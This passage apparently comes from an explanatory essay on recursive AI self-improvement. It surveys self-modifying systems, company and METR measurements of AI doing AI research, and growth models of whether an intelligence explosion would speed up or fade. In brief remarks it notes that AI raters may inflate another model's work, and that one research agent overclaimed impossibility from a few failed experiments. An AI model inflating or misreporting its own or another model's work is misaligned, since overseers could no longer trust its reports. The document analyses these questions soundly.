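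*Hyperagents* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting the system edit the procedure that proposes changes. Researchers had written the earlier system's instructions for diagnosing failures and suggesting improvements. The new system rewrote these too, adding a lasting memory and a way to track performance over time. Some of these additions also helped when the researchers moved the system to a different kind of task. The underlying model stayed fixed, and people still chose the tasks and the scoring.

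### Rewriting the code that trains the model

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improves programs that can be scored automatically. Google's Gemini models suggest changes to a program, an evaluator runs each new version, and the system uses the best versions as starting points for further changes (Novikov, Vũ et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Its mathematical results include a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969.

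AlphaEvolve's important result for self-modification was an improvement to the software that trains Gemini. The system found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces, which made that operation 23 per cent faster on average and shortened Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. A Gemini model therefore helped to speed up the training of later Gemini models. This is closer to building a successor than to self-modification, because the model that suggested the change didn't become more capable.

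Engineers set the test, which was easy to score because a multiplication is either correct or not and its speed can be timed. The paper calls the gains moderate and says that each turn of the feedback loop takes months. If each turn took six months and cut training time by another 1 per cent, training would become twice as fast after about 35 years. The same method could find savings elsewhere, but this example alone is far from a takeoff.

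### Rewriting the weights

A language model can also affect its own weights by producing the data used to train it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SEAL that learns which data work best. In one experiment, a model with seven billion weights read a short passage and wrote notes on its implications. An ordinary training program updated the model on those notes, and the updated model then answered questions about the passage without access to it. The researchers compared many sets of notes and trained the model to write the kind that led to better answers.

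The model scored 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone and 39.7 per cent after training on its own notes as well. After two rounds of learning to write better notes, it scored 47 per cent. Notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3 per cent, so the small model had learned to write its own training notes about as well as GPT-4.1 could write them.

In a second experiment, with abstract visual puzzles, a smaller model also chose settings for its own training, such as the learning rate. Its success rate rose from 20 to 72.5 per cent, though it solved every puzzle in this small, carefully selected group when people chose the settings.

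SEAL therefore changed its weights without understanding them. The model chose what to study and sometimes how, while a fixed training program calculated the change to each weight. People supplied the questions. Each trial update took 30 to 45 seconds, so trying many sets of notes takes a lot of computing time. The gains began to level off after two rounds. When the model learned one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones, which is a serious problem for a system that is supposed to keep improving itself.

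*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the model more control over the test. One model writes short programming problems and tries to solve them, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. The model gets a higher reward for problems it solves only some of the time, because it learns nothing from those it always or never solves. This training raised average scores on mathematics and coding tests by 5.7 points for a model with three billion weights, 10.2 points for one with seven billion and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. But the interpreter still determined which answers were correct, and the training method stayed fixed.

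| System | What it changed | What stayed fixed | Who set the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold | Weights, archive and selection rule | People | 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench in 80 rounds |
| AlphaEvolve | Part of Gemini's training software | Weights of the models making suggestions | People | Training time down 1 per cent; each further turn takes months |
| SEAL | Weights, through its own notes | Training program and network design | People | 33.5 to 47 per cent; gains then began to level off |
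| Absolute Zero | Weights, through its own exercises | Training method and interpreter | The model wrote the exercises; the interpreter marked them | Up 5.7 to 13.2 points, with larger models gaining more |

None of these systems could do the range of intellectual work an average adult can do, and the SEAL model was small even by the standards of its time. Yet each could change some part of itself or of the process that made its successors. A system therefore doesn't need to be human-equivalent to modify part of itself. These systems lacked a way to improve all their parts together, using tests that would remain useful as the systems became more capable.

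### Permission to change one's own mind

Even a general intelligence might not have access to its own weights. In an online discussion of AGI, one participant argued that humans have general intelligence but are not superintelligent, partly because we can't rewrite our instincts. Another asked why a weak AGI wouldn't be in the same position. A language model can't get more computing power or train its own weights unless people arrange it, and most humans in its place couldn't either.

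The comparison with humans is useful, but the limits on self-modification have different causes. No surgeon could give a person the ability to adjust their own synapses at will. Lack of permission is the easiest of a language model's limits to remove, because an engineer could give the model access to a copy of its weights and a training program in an afternoon. The weights would still be hard to interpret, and changes to them would still be hard to test.

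The first participant replied that training might give the general part of a mind more power over the rest. The second doubted that this could happen with current designs, because the training program changes the weights from outside and gives the network no means of editing them. He considered some exotic exceptions, including a network that treats words as a programming language for its own behaviour, so that what it writes controls how it thinks next.

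A mild form of self-modification is already common. A model that writes a plan and then reads it changes its later behaviour without changing its weights, and a scaffold with a memory file lets such changes last from one task to the next. People do something similar when they write themselves a list of rules, which can make them more effective, but only within the limits of their own minds.

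## How much AI research can AI systems do today?

Engineers can train a language model without being able to interpret its weights, so a model might build a successor without understanding its own weights. Like the engineers, it would need to write the training code, run experiments, study the results and decide what to try next.

AI R&D is the research and engineering by which people make better AI systems, and AI companies have started to measure how much of it their systems already do. The research organization Epoch AI divides it into six phases, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists as deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. The evidence on how much AI systems do is strongest for building and weakest for deciding what to work on. Most of it comes from companies that sell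 the systems, so the few independent checks deserve extra weight.

### Writing the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its shared codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code. The figure may be slightly too low, because the method for crediting lines to Claude misses some, and other programs generate part of the remainder.

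The resulting speed-up is harder to estimate. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If an engineer used to spend half the day writing code and now writes it eight times as fast, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8.

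Some of the new code would never have existed without AI. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the supervising engineer thought a person would have needed four years for the same work. But Anthropic cites this as work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it didn't save anyone four years. For this reason, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, separates speed from value in its survey of AI users. Speed is the difference in how long tasks take, while value is what a worker's team or managers would find useful. Speed figures can be high when people use AI for tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before.

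Anthropic's staff disagree somewhat about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. Claude also reviews proposed code changes. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents. People still review code too, and they have become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown.

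### Running experiments

To test an idea for cheaper training, a researcher changes the code, trains a model and compares the scores. Anthropic tests a small version of this loop whenever it releases a model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

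The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. Engineers have presumably removed most of the waste from the code that trains its largest models, and AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent cut in Gemini's training time is probably a better guide to how much remains. The comparison between the two Claude models is still informative, because both had the same task.

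In a longer project, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Researchers score a method by how much it closes the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If these are 60 and 80, a method that gets the strong model to 70 closes half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using roughly $18,000 of computing.

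The agents designed every experiment themselves, which goes well beyond coding. They had about ten times the hours two people work in a normal week. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could try one change after another and use a score to decide which to keep.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as an AI that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay.

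Hours and dollars measure effort, but OpenAI also measured results by having a model classify how its researchers' tasks turned out. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This is compatible with calling the system an intern, since interns also need help, but it means that a researcher usually couldn't hand over half a day's work and get a successful result without stepping in.

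In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, saving researchers several weeks. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which a model learns to behave as a useful assistant. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on the models doesn't mention Sol's contribution, so outsiders can't tell how large it was. Because Luna is the smaller model, this is not yet a case of an AI building something better than itself.

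### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI R&D Claude performs. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

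"Leads" is a strong word for this, because a person still chooses the task and gives the instruction. The index also measures the share of work, and a small share could include most of the important decisions.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. A model might rate another Claude's work too highly, or miss a human decision that nobody wrote down. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Raj's *AI is now building AI* notes that the company plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key measurements. Until then, the rise from 1 to 26 per cent is more believable than either number alone, since the same bias would probably affect both.

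Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports another Anthropic study, which found that agents at the company spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. If people answered instantly, those sessions would take a fifth of the time. But some of the answers require thought, and that thinking may be what an agent can't yet do for itself.

### Choosing questions and judging answers

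Nobody has good evidence about whether AI systems can choose worthwhile research questions. In the projects described so far, people chose the problem. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced, but this may be only because researchers prefer to do their own planning.

Anthropic has tested models on a smaller kind of choice, which is what to do next partway through an investigation. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, such as following a wrong lead about why a training run kept crashing. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. It chose the model's step 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and 64 per cent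 of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

These figures don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the test used moments when the researchers had gone wrong. Even an average suggestion might often beat a mistake. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The improvement between models is better evidence, though with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

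Kirgis and colleagues ran a more demanding test with the researchers behind two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave an AI agent the main research question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, separate credits for running experiments, and access to the web, where the papers' findings had not yet appeared. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

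Claude Opus 4.8 completed all the research engineering. It reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered this part of a survey had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first attempts, but gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours based on small, unconvincing experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six ways to build the detector, dropped them all within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called it "a huge leap" to infer impossibility from a few failures. Both agents finished with more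 than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents were better at finding faults than at responding to them. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, including that the data was hand-picked. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. It is unclear how well the reviewer could judge papers, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

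Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the core team also disclose that they were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and saw much the same failures, although this agent overspent instead, using its whole budget in just over two days. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model on the research itself because the company had limited that model's abilities in AI R&D, and newer models have come out since. So the study is good evidence about what agents could do in mid-2026, but it may already understate what the best ones can do.

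The same researchers also tried a form of self-modification. They gave Claude Fable 5 the records of some failed pilot runs and asked it to improve the agents' scaffold. The model made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none of them seemed to fix the basic problems. Anthropic had limited this model's research abilities, so the failure may be weak evidence of how an unrestricted model would do.

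Other groups have had more success with ordinary peer review. A workshop in 2025 would have accepted one of three papers by an automated system called AI Scientist-v2, and the company Intology reported that a main conference accepted a paper by its system Zochi. But peer review is a noisy test. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. Two careful reviews by people who spent months on the same question are probably better evidence of whether an AI can do research than one acceptance through ordinary peer review.

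### Faster progress without full automation

An AI that can't complete a research project alone might still greatly speed up the people who can. The best evidence on this is newer than the company reports and comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team examined training records, staffing data and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

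METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. Its central estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

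The number changes with the method. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* also report figures from system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes with new models.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's central estimate, from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
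| METR's range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times |

The last row, unlike the others, shows employees' estimates of how much more productive they were than they would be without AI, mostly from informal polls on Slack. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already noted that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was 4 times, but Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat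 lower.

METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't a cause. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Infobae reports that the acceleration might be smaller than it looks, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

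Readers also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepts that this makes the work harder to verify but argues that the details would help other companies speed up too. That is a reasonable motive, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the 80 per cent estimate.

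METR's finding is compatible with the rejected papers. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. The models sped up the work mainly as assistants. METR had criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it could do all of it.

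### Separate milestones for coders and researchers

Some forecasters therefore track AI's progress at AI research separately from general intelligence. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027, tracks two milestones: an "automated coder", which could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company, and an automated researcher, which could replace the researchers as well. An AI could reach either milestone without being able to teach a class or run a shop.

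METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* explains why the research milestone matters in its own right. In some economic models, automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. If those models are right, most of the change could happen before anyone agreed that an AI was human-equivalent. A high level of automation doesn't settle whether the gains would build on one another in this way.

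The two milestones are separate because an automated coder would still need people to choose experiments and interpret the results. Current systems haven't clearly reached even the first. A model that writes 80 per cent of the code hasn't replaced the programmers, who still decide what much of it should do and check the result.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR expects, based on its pilot study, that if trends hold, agents may match human researchers on difficult, months-long projects in under a decade. thezvi thinks METR's newer results are several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline, and suggests that, by naive extrapolation, an AI able to build its successor without human help is less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that the abilities agents still lack, such as knowing when to abandon an approach, will improve as steadily as benchmark scores.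 The rejected papers give some reason to doubt that assumption, though they can't rule it out.

### Could research ability come first?

There are good reasons to expect AI systems to be able to do AI research before they match humans at everything else. Almost all the work happens on computers, many of the results can be scored, and the companies that train the models want this skill more than most others. AI systems learned to code, at least, earlier than Hall forecast.

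Anthropic also argues that most AI research is incremental. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. An AI could do most of this work without being able to think of the next Transformer. The company suspects that research judgement is just another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes.

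However, the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed because they lost track of time, forgot instructions over several days, and kept improving a plan they should have dropped, not because they knew too little about AI. Those faults would also make someone a poor lawyer or manager. The researchers see a similar weakness in results from Epoch AI, where leading models kept notes on a complex board game but played no better after 30 attempts. If general faults like these are what prevent an AI from doing research alone, fixing them would also improve it at most other intellectual work. An automated researcher might then arrive only shortly before a human-equivalent AI, or at about the same time.

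This objection is stronger against a fully automated researcher than against a system that does most of the research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended questions like the ones they set. If most of it comes from improving results on well-defined measurements, agents already have much of the skill required, and people can supply the rest. If an agent needs a decision every four hours and a researcher can make it in five minutes, one researcher could direct 48 agents. A company working this way could keep building better models for some time using AI that still failed ordinary tests of human equivalence and couldn't have built any of those models alone.

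## When does self-improvement accelerate, and when does it fade?

Humans have been improving AI since the 1950s without setting off a takeoff, and they have needed more and more researchers and computers to keep making progress. An AI that could do everything a human AI researcher does would only match their ability. If a company with 10,000 researchers adds one such AI, its research workforce grows by 0.01 per cent, so an advance that would have taken a year arrives at most 53 minutes early.

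The result changes a lot if the company can run many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. An AI agent uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. If an expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than today's systems, OpenAI could have the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

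Research would then speed up a great deal, but perhaps only once. For the pace to keep rising, each improvement in AI must speed up research more than using up one of the easier discoveries slows it down.

### A model of research that feeds on itself

Most attempts to work this out start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 for technological progress in general. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

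growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the quality of the software, which one might measure by how many AI researchers a given computer can run. *L* is the amount of research labour, and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how progress scales with the number of researchers working at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the quality makes a given percentage gain twice as hard.

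With a fixed number of human researchers and a β of 1, every doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next takes a year and the one after that two years. People can keep up a steady pace only by constantly adding researchers, as they have in farming and chipmaking.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes:

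growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^λ × *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ − β)

Growth therefore speeds up as *A* rises only if λ is greater than β. Economists usually express this as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research. *r* is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if below 1.

Take β = 1 and λ = 1.2. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes only 0.87 times as long. Added together, all the doublings there could ever be would take:

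1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + 0.66 + … ≈ 7.7 times as long as the first

If the first doubling took six months and the equation held forever, software quality would become infinite in slightly under four years. With λ = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last, so the software never stops improving, but it improves more and more slowly.

| λ (with β = 1) | *r* | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about 1,000-fold) |
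|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 21 months | 10 years |

People often call the two outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", but the contrast takes a while to show. Even in the bottom row, software becomes 1,000 times better in a decade without any human researchers or new computers. The ratio *r* determines only whether improvement speeds up or slows down. How sharply it does so depends on the difference between λ and β. If they were 0.6 and 0.5, *r* would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 93 per cent as long as the last instead of 87 per cent.

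### Chain reactions and generation times

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by piling up layers of graphite and uranium. Each splitting atom releases neutrons, which may split more atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to even slightly more than one neutron in the next round, and dies out if the average is slightly below one. The team added layer after layer without dramatic effect until the average passed 1. At 1.0006, the reaction doubled about every two minutes. Yudkowsky thought an AI project might likewise add one ability after another, with people still doing most of the work, until its improvements began to sustain themselves.

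The comparison shows how a small change can have a large effect near a threshold, but it is misleading about what happens below the threshold. A chain reaction with a multiplication factor just under 1 soon dies out, whereas research with an *r* just under 1 continues for a long time.

The reactor also shows that the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes, not just on how much each round adds. A small fraction of the neutrons don't appear until seconds after an atom splits, which raises the average length of a round to about a tenth of a second. Without that delay, the reaction in the same reactor would have doubled every second or two. The equivalent in AI research is what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to go round the feedback loop once. A better training method doesn't help anyone do research until somebody has trained a model with it.

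Ord shows that this rules out the equation's infinite result unless the time per round shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every round takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year, and four finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. The growth can still be faster than exponential. Some rounds are much shorter than others, since an AI can rewrite its scaffold in minutes, while Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more.

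The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same issue more generally in *Superintelligence* (2014), writing that the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If growth is measured in percentages, *L*^λ in Jones's equation corresponds to the effort and *A*^β to the difficulty. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which an AI supplies most of the effort for its own improvement. A single human-equivalent AI in a large company would be far short of that point.

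Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might be low around human level, partly because an AI that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb everything in the world's libraries. Today's language models have already been trained on much of that text, so most of this easy progress has already been made.

### The work that AI can't yet do

The calculation so far assumes that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that it does 90 per cent of the work instantly. People still have to do the remaining 10 per cent, so by Amdahl's law the research can go at most ten times as fast. If the AI does its share only ten times as fast as people would, the overall speed-up is about 5.3.

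The maximum speed-up rises quickly as AI takes over the remaining tasks, reaching 100 times when AI does 99 per cent of all the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this limit into a growth model that separates two effects of better technology. Greater efficiency lets the same computers do more research, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, extra copies of an AI help little if they all lack the same skill. If each doubling of the technology also halved the human share, a maximum speed-up of ten times would become 20, then 40, and people would hold up progress less and less.

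How human equivalence is defined matters here, because an AI that only matched an average adult might leave the hardest part of the research to people, no matter how many copies its owner ran.

### Estimates of *r*

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change and publish the results. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of tests, and converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. This gave an *r* of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

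The data for other fields is much poorer. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which it compared with the number of people publishing papers. The median estimate was above 1 in all four fields, but the difference from 1 was not statistically significant in any of them.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counted papers too and added language models. For OpenAI, they tried a different method based on the growth of its staff and computing power since late 2022, and those figures imply an *r* of about 0.96.

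| Field | Estimated *r* | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (Epoch AI) | 0.83, standard error 0.15 | Chess may be unlike AI research |
| Computer vision and reinforcement learning (Ho and Whitfill) | Central estimates above 1; 90 per cent intervals of 0.73 to 2.1 and 0.38 to 2.7 | Papers are a poor measure of effort |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | Central estimate about 1.9; 90 per cent interval 1.07 to 3.2 | Papers are a poor measure of effort |
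| OpenAI since 2022 (from Ho and Whitfill's figures) | About 0.96 | Leaves out ideas from outside the company |
| Whole US economy (Epoch AI) | 0.25 to 0.32 | Says little about software |

The errors may bias *r* in either direction. A count of language papers, for instance, misses the computer vision research that contributed to the design of language models. Ho and Whitfill think outside effort has probably grown more slowly than effort inside the companies, in which case counting it would raise *r*. But computing power grew enormously over the same years, and some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may have depended on bigger computers. Correcting for that would lower *r*.

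Chan and colleagues use the more optimistic figures, averaging Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 76 per cent as long as the last, and after about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as today.

But a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, a tenfold acceleration would take nearly two years. That is still fast, so the conclusion depends much more on whether *r* is above 1 than on λ.

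In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) interpret the evidence as suggesting that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. A follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, simulates the loop with a fixed amount of computing power and assumes that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching its limits. A reader of its LessWrong version objected that many of the inputs were little better than guesses, and worried that the mathematics would make them look like evidence. That warning is fair for all of these forecasts, because a model can show what follows from an *r* of 1.2, but no one can yet tell from the data whether *r* is 1.2 or 0.8.

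### Can more researchers make up for too few computers?

Researchers in AI spend much of their time testing ideas, which takes computing power. Twenty million AI researchers might therefore have more ideas than they have the computing power to test. This would matter less if extra thought could replace experiments, for example by finding tests that need less computing power or ruling out bad ideas in advance.

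*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure this from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company can easily replace researchers with computing, it should respond by buying far more computing per employee. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, each input can replace the other fairly well. When it is close to 0, a surplus of one is useless without more of the other, as with car bodies and engines.

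Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 with one model and −0.10 with another. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first model counts raw computing power, which became cheaper. The second counts experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs, and these experiments became more expensive because the runs grew so quickly. An explosion in software alone looks possible under the first model. Under the second, it could happen only if new ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

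Their data can't distinguish between the two. They had only 27 observations, and because companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing, they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu's method works even if the proportion they assumed is wrong, as long as the true proportion stayed the same over time, but nobody knows whether it did.

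Between those extremes, extra researchers may always help a little but be unable to fully make up for a lack of computers. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending goes on computing. On the simplest assumption, labour alone then has only a third of the effect, so their estimates of *r* should be divided by three. Every central estimate is then below 1, including the one for language models, which falls from 1.9 to about 0.6.

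AI researchers might avoid part of the problem by learning more from small experiments. People already use small training runs to predict how larger ones will turn out. But some good ideas are useful only on a large scale. The Transformer, for example, has a much bigger advantage over older designs when it is trained with a lot of computing power. A company with a fixed stock of computers could therefore keep discovering better methods without being able to benefit from them.

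Ho and Whitfill suggest settling some of this with an experiment in which a company randomly assigns different amounts of computing power to its research teams and compares their progress. This would be expensive, and small teams might not behave like a whole company, but it would be much better evidence than 27 observations of companies whose staff, computers and training runs all grew together.

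### How much a better model adds to research

Cunningham and colleagues instead asked how much each new model helps researchers make the next one. Two of the nine economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they wanted to know whether to expect AI capabilities to accelerate. Their criterion is "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour or computing power.

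When software efficiency doubles, a company can train a model that scores about 4.5 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that *r* is about 1, since research inputs and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. To keep progress at the same pace after each doubling, the new model therefore has to double how much research the company can do, which is an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

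Cunningham and colleagues then compared this with experience at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies found no clear productivity gain from AI. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent for each of the 16 points, so the company would have been below the threshold even if the staff were right, and they think the estimate is probably too high.

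At 9 per cent per point, each doubling of efficiency would increase research by just under 50 per cent instead of 100. With β = 1 and no new people or computers, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last, so progress would slow down even though AI was helping to improve AI.

The margin disappears if software efficiency has recently grown tenfold a year, as one estimate in the same paper suggests. In that case *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7 per cent, below the observed 9. But research inputs may also have grown more than threefold, which would lower *r* and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding rose 100-fold in six months.

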